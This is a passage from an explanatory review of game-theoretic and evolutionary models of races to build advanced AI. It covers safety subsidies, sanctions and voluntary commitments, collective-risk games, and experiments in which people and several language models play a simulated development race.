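The disaster doesn't cancel out here, because each developer's own safety work reduces the total risk. When safety work becomes twice as effective, the developers shift some of their computing power to performance. The risk falls to 12 percent, but it would have fallen to 9 percent if they had kept the same split, so they use only part of the gain to improve performance. Gan's labs responded to extra safety work in a similar way. The sharp reversals in *Safety Not Guaranteed* arise partly because its states have only a few versions to choose from, so a small safety advance can make them switch to a much riskier one. Safety research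 is less likely to backfire where developers can adjust their precautions gradually.

### Which developer to subsidise

A government could also subsidise computing power for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy makes the race almost perfectly safe, provided that the developers would lose something besides the prize in a disaster. The other developers can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can focus on safety. A small subsidy can make the race less safe if θ is high enough, because it adds to performance without ending the contest. The result for large subsidies also assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. A developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might spend the subsidy on speed.

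Jensen and colleagues consider a case where one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing power, and a moderate subsidy halves the price. If the safety tax is fairly high, subsidising the stronger developer is safer, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on it to neglect safety. If the tax is very high, it is best to subsidise neither. If the tax is low and both developers can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is safer than subsidising the stronger, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to neglect it. These findings come from numerical solutions for many combinations of inputs, not from proofs, so there may be exceptions.

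In the model, a government subsidy for the more cautious developer makes the race safer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer believes that safety is far easier to achieve than it is. If the two disagree only moderately about this, the same subsidy can make the race more dangerous. When the cautious developer is cautious because it would lose more in a disaster, the government often does better to subsidise its less worried rival. With a secure lead, the rival can put more into safety, and the cautious developer won't cut its precautions much to catch up. Subsidising the cautious developer instead puts pressure on the rival, which is more willing to cut precautions.

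## What do evolutionary models show when rivals copy what succeeds?

Most of the models so far assume that each rival can work out the best reply to the others. Real developers may know too little about the danger, or about one another, to do this. In evolutionary models, they only need to see who is doing well and copy them. The habits that spread this way may or may not be good for developers as a whole.

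### Imitation and risk dominance

In the race model of Han and colleagues, 100 developers race each other in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with that of another, chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other earns, e is again the constant 2.718, and β measures how strongly success affects imitation. When β is 0.1, a developer copies an equally successful one half the time and one that earns 10 more 73 percent of the time. Occasionally a developer also tries a strategy at random. If this is rare, nearly everyone uses the same strategy most of the time, until a newcomer's different strategy spreads to the whole population.

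When each of two strategies can resist newcomers once everyone uses it, risk dominance determines which prevails in the long run. The risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against an opponent equally likely to use either. In a large population, it replaces the other strategy more easily than the other replaces it. In the earlier stag hunt, a side had to be 82 percent sure of its rival's restraint for holding back to be the better choice at a 10 percent risk of disaster, but only 40 percent sure at a 15 percent risk. Racing is therefore risk-dominant at the 10 percent risk, and holding back is risk-dominant at 15 percent.

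### The dilemma zone

In Han and colleagues' race, a safe developer advances one step per round and an unsafe one advances v steps, where v is greater than 1. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers that tie share it. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of suffering a private setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Both also earn small profits along the way, but these hardly matter if the prize is large and the race is short.

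Suppose the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish and v is 1.5. Ignoring the small profits, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Against an always-safe opponent | Against an always-unsafe opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | 150(1 − p) | 75(1 − p) |

Two safe developers share the prize after 100 rounds, so each earns 50 per round. An unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds, so before allowing for setbacks it earns 150 per round if it wins the whole prize and 75 if it shares the prize equally.

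If everyone is safe, each developer earns more than if everyone is unsafe when 1 is greater than v(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/v.

To find out which strategy is risk-dominant, add up each row of the table. Always-safe has the higher total when 1 is greater than 3v(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

When v is 1.5, these boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. The dilemma zone lies between them. In this zone, developers would do better if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. At a risk of 60 percent, for example, safe developers earn 50 from racing each other, but a lone unsafe newcomer earns 60. The newcomer's strategy takes over the population about two times in three, and after that everyone earns 30.

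The dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 percent. Above that, the race is a stag hunt, but being unsafe remains risk-dominant until the risk reaches 78 percent.

When the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, forcing developers to be safe lowers their total payoff. At a risk of 20 percent, for example, unsafe developers earn 60 each and safe ones 50. Han and colleagues therefore warn against regulating a race without knowing which zone it is in. But this result depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes sense if developers start a new race as soon as one ends. If there is only one prize and winning it early brings no extra benefit, safe developers do better as a group at any risk above zero, and the dilemma zone runs from 0 to 67 percent. So the argument for letting developers take risks is weaker for a technology they will race to build only once.

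When the risk is above 78 percent, safety prevails in the long run, but this can take a very long time. At a risk of 90 percent, a lone safe developer among unsafe ones earns nothing, while the others earn 7.5 each. Its strategy takes over only once in several thousand tries. A race that lasts a few years could end long before an unsafe industry became safe.

In a short race, the model's conditionally safe developers, which start safe and then copy their opponent, do no better against unsafe developers than always-safe ones do. An unsafe opponent gains half a step in the first round, and the conditional developer never makes it up. In a later version of the race, which researchers have also tested with people and language models, developers can start unsafe and then copy their opponent. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), evolution in that version favours always being unsafe when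 the maximum setback risk is 10 percent, starting unsafe and then copying when it is 60 percent, and conditional safety when it is 90 percent.

Adding developers widens the dilemma zone. With N developers in each race, the upper boundary becomes

1 − 1/(N × H × v),

where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. It rises from 78 percent with two developers to 94 percent with five, because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. The lower boundary doesn't change.

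### When the prize is far away

In a very long race, the profits earned along the way matter more than the prize. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, developers share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and safety costs 1 per round. Two safe developers earn 1 each, while two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, where p is the risk of a setback. Safety is therefore collectively better if p is above 50 percent.

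Conditional safety now works well because an unsafe opponent gains an advantage in only one of many rounds. It is risk-dominant over always being unsafe when the setback risk is above 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, developers are therefore safer than is best for the group, and Han and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range. Monitoring can make developers even more overcautious. If unsafe developers have a 50 percent chance each round of being caught and earning nothing, always being safe is risk-dominant at any setback risk, although unsafe development would be better for the group up to 33 percent.

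The conclusion about conditional safety depends on a questionable assumption in the payoff formula. A conditional developer that meets an unsafe one is also unsafe in nearly every round, but the formula applies the risk of a setback only to its opponent. If both faced that risk, the threshold for conditional safety would rise from 25 to 50 percent, and developers in this example would no longer be too careful. Sharing the loss changes the formula in the same way, which is why Han and colleagues found more risk-taking in long races when an accident hurt both developers.

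### Sanctions and rewards

Companies can slow down a careless competitor by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share knowledge with it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add developers that are always safe and slow down opponents that are not, at some cost to their own speed. If a sanction costs both sides k steps per round, their conditions for a short race with a large prize imply that sanctioning is risk-dominant over being unsafe when p exceeds about

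1 − 1/(3v − 2k).

When v is 1.5, this threshold is 78 percent without sanctions, 71 percent if k is 0.5 and 60 percent if k is 1. If k is 1.5, the unsafe developer can't advance and the threshold falls to 33 percent, the point at which safety becomes collectively better.

In most social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender. In this race, it can work even when it stops both developers from advancing, because the unsafe one doesn't reach the prize. But the effect may not last, because once no unsafe developers are left, safe developers who wouldn't punish do just as well as those who would. They may gradually replace the punishers, and then unsafe developers can return.

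Sanctions that slow the punisher only a little can lead to too much caution. If they cut an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's own from 1 to 0.7, the punisher wins the race. Safe behavior can then spread even at low risks, where taking chances would have been collectively better.

Rewards avoid this problem. In the same model, developers can slow themselves down to help a safe opponent go faster. Rewarders stay rare because developers who accept help without giving any do better. Within the dilemma zone, rewards reduce unsafe behaviour more than sanctions do only if they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient by much more. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the better choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that sanctions may be stronger when it is clearly high. This is reasonable advice when a setback harms only the developer that suffers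 it. If an accident could ruin everybody, however, being too lenient might do far more harm than being too strict, and uncertainty about the risk would no longer be a reason to avoid sanctions.

### Voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a remedy that doesn't require a regulator to know the risk. Two developers can agree before a race to be safe, and if one breaks the agreement, the other slows it down. A developer that refuses to commit can take risks without sanction.

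In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy is to be safe with a partner that has also committed, punish cheating, and be unsafe with anyone who refuses to commit. At a 60 percent risk, two committed developers earn 50 each. If one refuses, both are unsafe and earn 30 each, so refusing no longer gives an advantage. If making an agreement reduces payoffs only slightly, this strategy is risk-dominant over refusing whenever the risk p exceeds 1 − 1/v, which is also the threshold above which safety is collectively better. At lower risks, developers that refuse do better and their strategy spreads.

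In the simulations, voluntary commitments prevented the excessive caution that easily imposed sanctions caused when the risk of disaster was low. They also made developers safer in the dilemma zone when sanctions were not very efficient. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the sanctions. When sanctions were weak, some developers committed and then cheated.

These results depend on each developer knowing before the race whether its rival has committed, and on the injured party or an institution being able to detect cheating. Han and colleagues study only pairs, though they expect similar results in larger groups. Under the strategy, a developer responds to a rival's refusal to commit by developing unsafely. This deters refusal, but if a rival refuses anyway and the risk of disaster is shared, the response could increase the danger to both.

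### Developers with many connections

In the models above, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers in networks, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. When every developer has four neighbours, the results hardly change. When a few hubs have many neighbours and most developers have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common in the short-race dilemma zone.

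Hubs probably have this effect because they take part in many races and other developers copy them. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, the risk is 60 percent and the payoffs are those in the table. If the hub and its neighbours are all safe, it earns 1,000 per round. If it becomes unsafe, it earns 1,200 at first but only 600 after all its neighbours have copied it. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that the benefit of hubs almost disappeared when they divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, which stopped hubs from earning more just by taking part in more races.

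They also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best-connected ones, the hubs. In short races in the dilemma zone, making the hubs safe sharply reduced unsafe behaviour among everyone else. In long races, making only the largest hub safe usually made the whole population of 1,000 safe, even when the risk was low enough that unsafe development would have been collectively better.

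A regulator might therefore achieve a lot by focusing on a few influential companies. The result fits an industry where large companies compete in many separate markets better than a race for AGI among a handful of laboratories. If the laboratories all compete for the same prize, each has the same number of rivals.

### When a whole group shares the loss

Another family of evolutionary models, often applied to climate change, includes a shared loss but no race. In these collective-risk games, group members decide whether to contribute towards a common target. If too few do, everyone may suffer a loss, including those who contributed. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, showed that the risk of failure can lead people to cooperate even though each would prefer others to contribute. *Combination of institutional incentives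 for cooperative governance of risky commons* (2021), summarising this and later work, reports that people are much more willing to cooperate when the risk is high, and that cooperation collapses when it is low.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) applies this kind of game to AI researchers deciding whether to follow ethical guidelines. A researcher who complies gives up a fraction c of what they have. If too few members of a group comply, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses a fraction m of what they started with.

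A researcher's decision changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one short of the target. The researcher therefore does better by complying if the probability of this, multiplied by r and m, is greater than c. This condition is more likely to hold when the risk is higher, and usually less likely when the group is larger, since each member's decision is then less often decisive.

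The table applies this condition to a large population, leaving out random changes of strategy. A researcher who complies gives up 10 percent of what they have, and a disaster destroys everything. The last two columns show the share of researchers who must already comply before compliance can spread.

| Group size | Lowest risk at which compliance can last, if half must comply | Share needed at a 90% risk, if half must comply | Share needed at a 90% risk, if all must comply |
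|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 4% | 48% |
| 10 | 38% | 24% | 78% |
| 20 | 55% | 36% | 89% |

When the risk is below the value in the second column, nobody complies, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is above that value, there are two stable outcomes, as in a stag hunt. Either nobody complies, or enough do that many groups avoid the loss. Which outcome the population reaches depends on how many comply at the start.

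LaCroix and Mohseni find that random changes in behaviour can help cooperation succeed. They recommend seeking agreement in small groups, keeping the burden of compliance low and making sure people take the risk seriously. In their model, r and m are the risk and loss that researchers perceive, so cooperation can fail even when the danger is grave if they underestimate it.

Small groups help only if each one can prevent its own loss. If any careless developer could cause a global disaster, everyone able to build the technology has to be careful. Dividing these developers into smaller groups might make it easier to agree on rules, but it would not reduce the number who have to be careful.

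Some later models let the risk or the institutions change along with behaviour. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), cooperation can survive at a low risk if cooperating costs very little, but the population can always end up with nobody contributing and the risk at its maximum. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* finds that letting groups vote on whether to reward or punish their members leads to more cooperation than earlier designs, especially when the risk is low.

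### A shared loss in the race model

Sharing the loss does not change Han and colleagues' boundaries for a short race, because a setback in their model destroys only what a developer has earned in the race. A safe developer that loses to an unsafe one has earned almost nothing, so a shared setback takes almost nothing from it.

An accident that also destroyed something developers already had would give a different result. Suppose each developer owns other assets worth 50,000, five times the prize, and an accident destroys them too. With v at 1.5, the same risk whether one or both developers are unsafe, and payoffs again measured per round, the boundaries become:

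| What an accident destroys | Safety is collectively better above | Always-safe is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| Race earnings only | 33% | 78% |
| Unsafe developers' earnings and other assets | 3% | 10% |
| Both developers' earnings and other assets | 3% | 18% |

The zone where forcing developers to be safe lowers their total payoff shrinks from 33 to 3 percent, and it would be smaller still if the calculation included harm to the public. Han and colleagues' warning about over-regulation therefore applies mainly to accidents in which a developer loses little beyond its earnings from the race.

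The dilemma zone is about twice as wide when all developers share the loss from an accident as when only unsafe developers bear it, assuming the accident is the same size. If only unsafe developers suffer, safe ones look more successful and others copy them. A shared accident also ruins the safe developers, so it does less to make their strategy attractive. Han and colleagues argue in their paper on sanctions and rewards that the risks of an AI race fall more on individual developers and users than the risks of climate change do. That may be true of faulty products, but it is not true of an accident that would ruin every rival.

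All these models also assume that developers compare average payoffs, which include the risk of accidents that haven't happened yet. Real developers can copy only what they have seen. If unsafe development carried a 5 percent chance of a fatal shared disaster in each race, 95 percent of careless winners would look like examples to follow.

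## Do people and language models race as the theory predicts?

Two studies from 2026 had people and language models play a version of Han and colleagues' race, in which an accident sets back only the racer who has it. Older experiments include a loss that the whole group shares, but most have no prize for coming first.

### Two people in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an online experiment by Domingos and Han. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. They then saw what the other had chosen and who was ahead.

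Players earned money each round, in units worth two pence. When both players were safe, each earned 1 unit, and when both were unsafe, each earned 2. When only one was safe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. Whoever had gone furthest by the end won a prize of 100 units, which tied players shared. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

A setback wiped out everything a player had earned in the race, but only the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer one. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who lost the race kept its small earnings however often it had chosen unsafe development.

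The table gives each player's expected earnings if both make the same choice in every round. The predictions come from Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which players strongly tend to imitate successful ones. *Humans Are More Diverse* reconstructs the version used here. The last column covers people's choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by people |
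|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

The model predicts that unsafe development will almost disappear when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but people's behaviour in the experiment did not change. Domingos and Han can roughly reproduce the experimental pattern, but only by assuming that success has very little effect on whom players imitate. In their best fit, a player copies someone who earns 10 units more about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If imitation were purely random, the model's four strategies would be equally common and players would choose unsafe development half the time, so a fit to rates near 56 percent is weak support for the theory.

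People had a good reason to take some risk even at the highest level. In a nine-round race against an opponent who is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. That round carries a 10 percent risk of a setback but raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

The prediction for the 90 percent level also depends on setbacks being private, so that the winner's setback wipes out only the winner's earnings. If the other player is always unsafe, someone who is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind, loses the prize and escapes the risk. This strategy earns 16.6 units on average, while being unsafe throughout earns 6.8. If the winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings, the same strategy would earn only 1.7. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would be more or less careful under a shared disaster.

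Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent level later, after seeing that many participants began unsafely. People acted less safely at that level than at the other two, but the researchers ran the three levels at different times and with different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants at the 10 percent level, 23 percent at the 60 percent level and 43 percent at the 90 percent level. The difference in safety was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

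### Copying and catching up

After these results, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data and found that the clearest was people copying their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would choose it next were about 2.4 times as high. This would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing it to about 70 percent. Players were also more likely to choose safe development after their opponent had done so.

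This matters for the dynamic models, in which rivals slow down because they expect others to respond in kind. But in another regression, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the association is less than half as strong and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs. Each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so the researchers warn against reading these associations as the effect of one round's choice on the next.

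The finding in the paper's title, that people take more risk when they fall behind, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another that leaves out each player's opening choice. After a round in which the player had been unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which weaker teams take fewer precautions, gives a reason to expect players who are behind to take more risk, but the experiment is only slight evidence that they do.

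The experiment also can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so there is no comparison group that developed the technology alone. The prize was worth only £2, and a setback cost a participant little more than that. People who run companies would have much more at stake, as well as advisers and time to think, and it isn't obvious whether that would make them more careful.

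### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) puts seven language models into the two-player race, each playing against a copy of itself. The models are GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI; Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Most are small and inexpensive, although the paper's title calls them frontier models.

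Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the Gemini models. The next table gives the share of unsafe choices by five of the models at each maximum risk, based on ten races per level.

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
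|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

None of the five models follows the predicted pattern. The Gemini models choose unsafe development less often as the risk rises, but the decline is gradual, and they still choose it more than half the time when the risk is 90 percent. The two OpenAI models' choices hardly change with the risk.

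Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp switch. It chose unsafe development in nearly every decision at the 10 percent level and in almost none at 90 percent. Its overall rate of unsafe choices implies that it was also nearly always safe at 60 percent, where the evolutionary model predicts almost constant unsafe development. This was profitable, because at that level two players expect 59 units each if both are always safe and 27 if both are always unsafe. But Claude Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, which was likely to make the same choices, so the result doesn't show how it would treat a different rival, such as one of the Gemini models.

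The language models' play was also much less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues, who ran the study, sorted 760 records of play by the sequence of choices and positions and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used two, each starting with a round in which both players chose the safe option. Three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average rate as people, but about half of its records fitted none of the patterns. A language model that matches people's average rate may still be a poor substitute for them in an experiment.

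The opponent's last choice best predicted what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The gap between the players was a better predictor for GPT-5-nano, as was the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

### More companies, and what the models understood

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. Evolutionary theory suggests that unsafe development should spread more easily as more companies join the race. Neither model chose unsafe development steadily more often as the group grew. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose it 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. These were small pilot tests, with ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. Adding companies also changed the round payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even a clear trend would have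 been hard to interpret.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, which resembles the claim about people who fall behind. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the pattern reversed, with leaders unsafe 63 percent of the time and those in last place 50 percent. Being ahead may not have caused the leaders' higher rate, because a company that has often been unsafe will usually be ahead and will probably be unsafe again. The same problem affects any study of laggards in races where their own choices determine their position.

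Replacing the most cautious of these descriptions with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. People's own attitudes to risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played. A company that delegated decisions like these to a language model would therefore set much of its safety policy, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing the model and writing its instructions. If several rivals used the same model with similar instructions, they might all take the same risk at once.

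It is less clear whether the language models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested understanding thoroughly only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. When the researchers gave it a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice, its unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules were the same.

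In another test with a small model, researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and varied the story used to describe the race. Some stories shifted the model's choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but the story made no difference when Q meant safe. The larger models may understand the race much better, but nobody has tested them this way. A low rate of unsafe choices could come from weighing the risks or from a general preference for an option called "safe". That preference would be little help in a real decision where nobody had labelled the options.

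### Groups that share the loss

Experiments with a shared loss grew out of research on climate change. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) ran a laboratory version of the collective-risk game that Santos and Pacheco later analysed. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of the experiment, describes the design. Six people each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent.

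If everyone contributed an equal share of €20 and the group reached the target, each person was certain to keep €20. If nobody contributed, each could expect to keep €36 at the 10 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €4 at 90 percent. Groups therefore had a clear financial reason to reach the target only at the highest risk, and about half of the groups facing that risk still failed.

Contributions rose with the risk, but according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups narrowly missed the target, so their members gave up much of their money and remained exposed to the loss. Milinski and colleagues suggest that one reason is the temptation to hold back and let others make up the difference.

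### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Groups did much better in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), as long as they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. The researchers put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each group member 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before deciding, students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

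The game is a stag hunt. If the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, the tenth does best to contribute too, because €6 completes the target and avoids a loss of €15. If the others contribute nothing, the tenth can't reach the target alone and does best to contribute nothing.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel set it after everyone had contributed. Each extra chip in that range lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. A chip costs €1 and is worth 20 cents to its buyer, 15 from the lower risk and 5 that every chip pays, but it is worth €2 to the whole group. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though the average threshold and the size of the loss are the same.

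| What students knew | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold that triggered it ruined cooperation. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of students contributed at least what they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent contributed less. The theory predicts behaviour much better here than in the race experiment. However, it implies that nobody should contribute when the threshold is uncertain, and most students still gave something, often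 just their ten cheap chips.

Cooperation also depends on how uncertain the threshold is. With the same payoffs, buying an expensive chip becomes worthwhile for the individual if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for such a dividing line and found that cooperation tends to succeed when the uncertainty is small and to fail when it is large. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

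In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, both firms know how far they can go before development becomes dangerous. These experiments suggest that an agreement to stop at that limit would be harder to keep if neither firm knew where it was, even if both accepted that a disaster would be terrible. A race could make the problem worse, because a firm that breaks the agreement might win a prize at the other's expense, while someone who gives too little in a contribution game only saves money.

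### A contest in which everyone can lose

The closest thing to a race with a shared disaster is the game Port of Mars. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) reports how students at Arizona State University played it. Five players live in a settlement on Mars, and each divides ten blocks of time per round between maintaining the settlement and earning points. The settlement's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 every round, and each block spent on maintenance raises it by 1. The players must therefore spend half of their combined time to keep it level, before dealing with dust storms, crop failures and other unforeseeable events. If the settlement's health reaches zero, everybody dies and nobody wins. Otherwise, the player with the most points wins.

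The students played in a tournament with a $1,000 prize. To reach the next stage, a player had to belong to a surviving group and outscore most of its other members. As in the race models, time spent on safety protected everyone but reduced a player's own chance of winning.

Groups were more likely to survive if their members cared more about other people's rewards, according to a test before the game, and if they communicated more. The other traits that the researchers measured, including willingness to take risks, didn't explain which groups survived. Attitudes to risk also explained little in Domingos and Han's race and in Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment. The link with communication is only a correlation, because groups decided for themselves how much to talk, but it fits the high success rate among students who could exchange proposals and pledges about a known threshold. Participants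 in the two-person race couldn't make such pledges.

Port of Mars doesn't test the race models' main predictions. Every group played by the same rules, so the results can't show whether a larger prize, more rivals or a worse disaster would have made the players neglect the settlement. Researchers could test some of these predictions by slightly changing Domingos and Han's race so that the winner's setback wipes out both players' earnings, and then varying the prize.

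## Do real races fit the models' assumptions?

Most of the models assume that finishing first brings a large gain, that precautions slow rivals down, and that each rival is a single decision-maker with a settled view of the danger. The models differ in what rivals can see of each other. The race to build advanced AI produced evidence on all of these points in 2026, though much of it comes from the companies' own statements.

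### How much a lead is worth

So far, leads in AI have been short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model designed to reason at length before answering, which was released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later.

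Knowledge also spreads through published papers, staff who change employers, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose.

Short leads could make the race safer or more dangerous. If the loser soon has a product nearly as good as the winner's, enmity is low and nobody has much reason to skip precautions. But if the first to finish still takes most of the gains, short leads could add to the danger, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model the risk is highest when the race is close and everyone can see that it is.

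Past leads may also be a poor guide to the final one. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. If progress accelerates, a lead that means little today could be decisive. At the pace of Gan's racing labs, a lab three months behind would be only halfway through the takeoff when the leader finished.

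Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI is the best case for a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. That may well happen, but a lead doesn't have to last if the leader can use it to do something irreversible.

### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson's main objection is that there is no race. The race to the Moon had a finish line, but they see military AI as an accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no endpoint. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. They also argue that AI products have few network effects, meaning a product doesn't become much more useful as more people use it, so the first company to succeed can't easily lock in its customers.

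There may also be several races. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no common definition of the race, and its editors cite an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone. A country could lead in one and trail in another, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a single score decides who wins.

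The objection is serious for models in which the game ends when somebody finishes, including those of Armstrong, Abraham and Tan. It matters much less for Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, which has no final prize, only profits that continue until a disaster. Racing can still be an equilibrium in that model, so rivals can race dangerously even without a finish line.

The evidence about leaks fits the pacing model less well, because in that model a firm's progress does nothing to help its rival. Gan's case of complete openness, which removes the contest, is closer to what Arbel and Tokson describe. But real leaks take months, so they weaken the incentive to race without removing it.

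Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race can create one, because each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent. In a stag hunt, a government that keeps hearing that its rival is racing is unlikely to trust that rival enough to hold back. Similarly, Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a country could attack a rival's AGI project out of fear that the rival is close to a disarming capability, even if that capability is a fantasy.

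### What a pause costs

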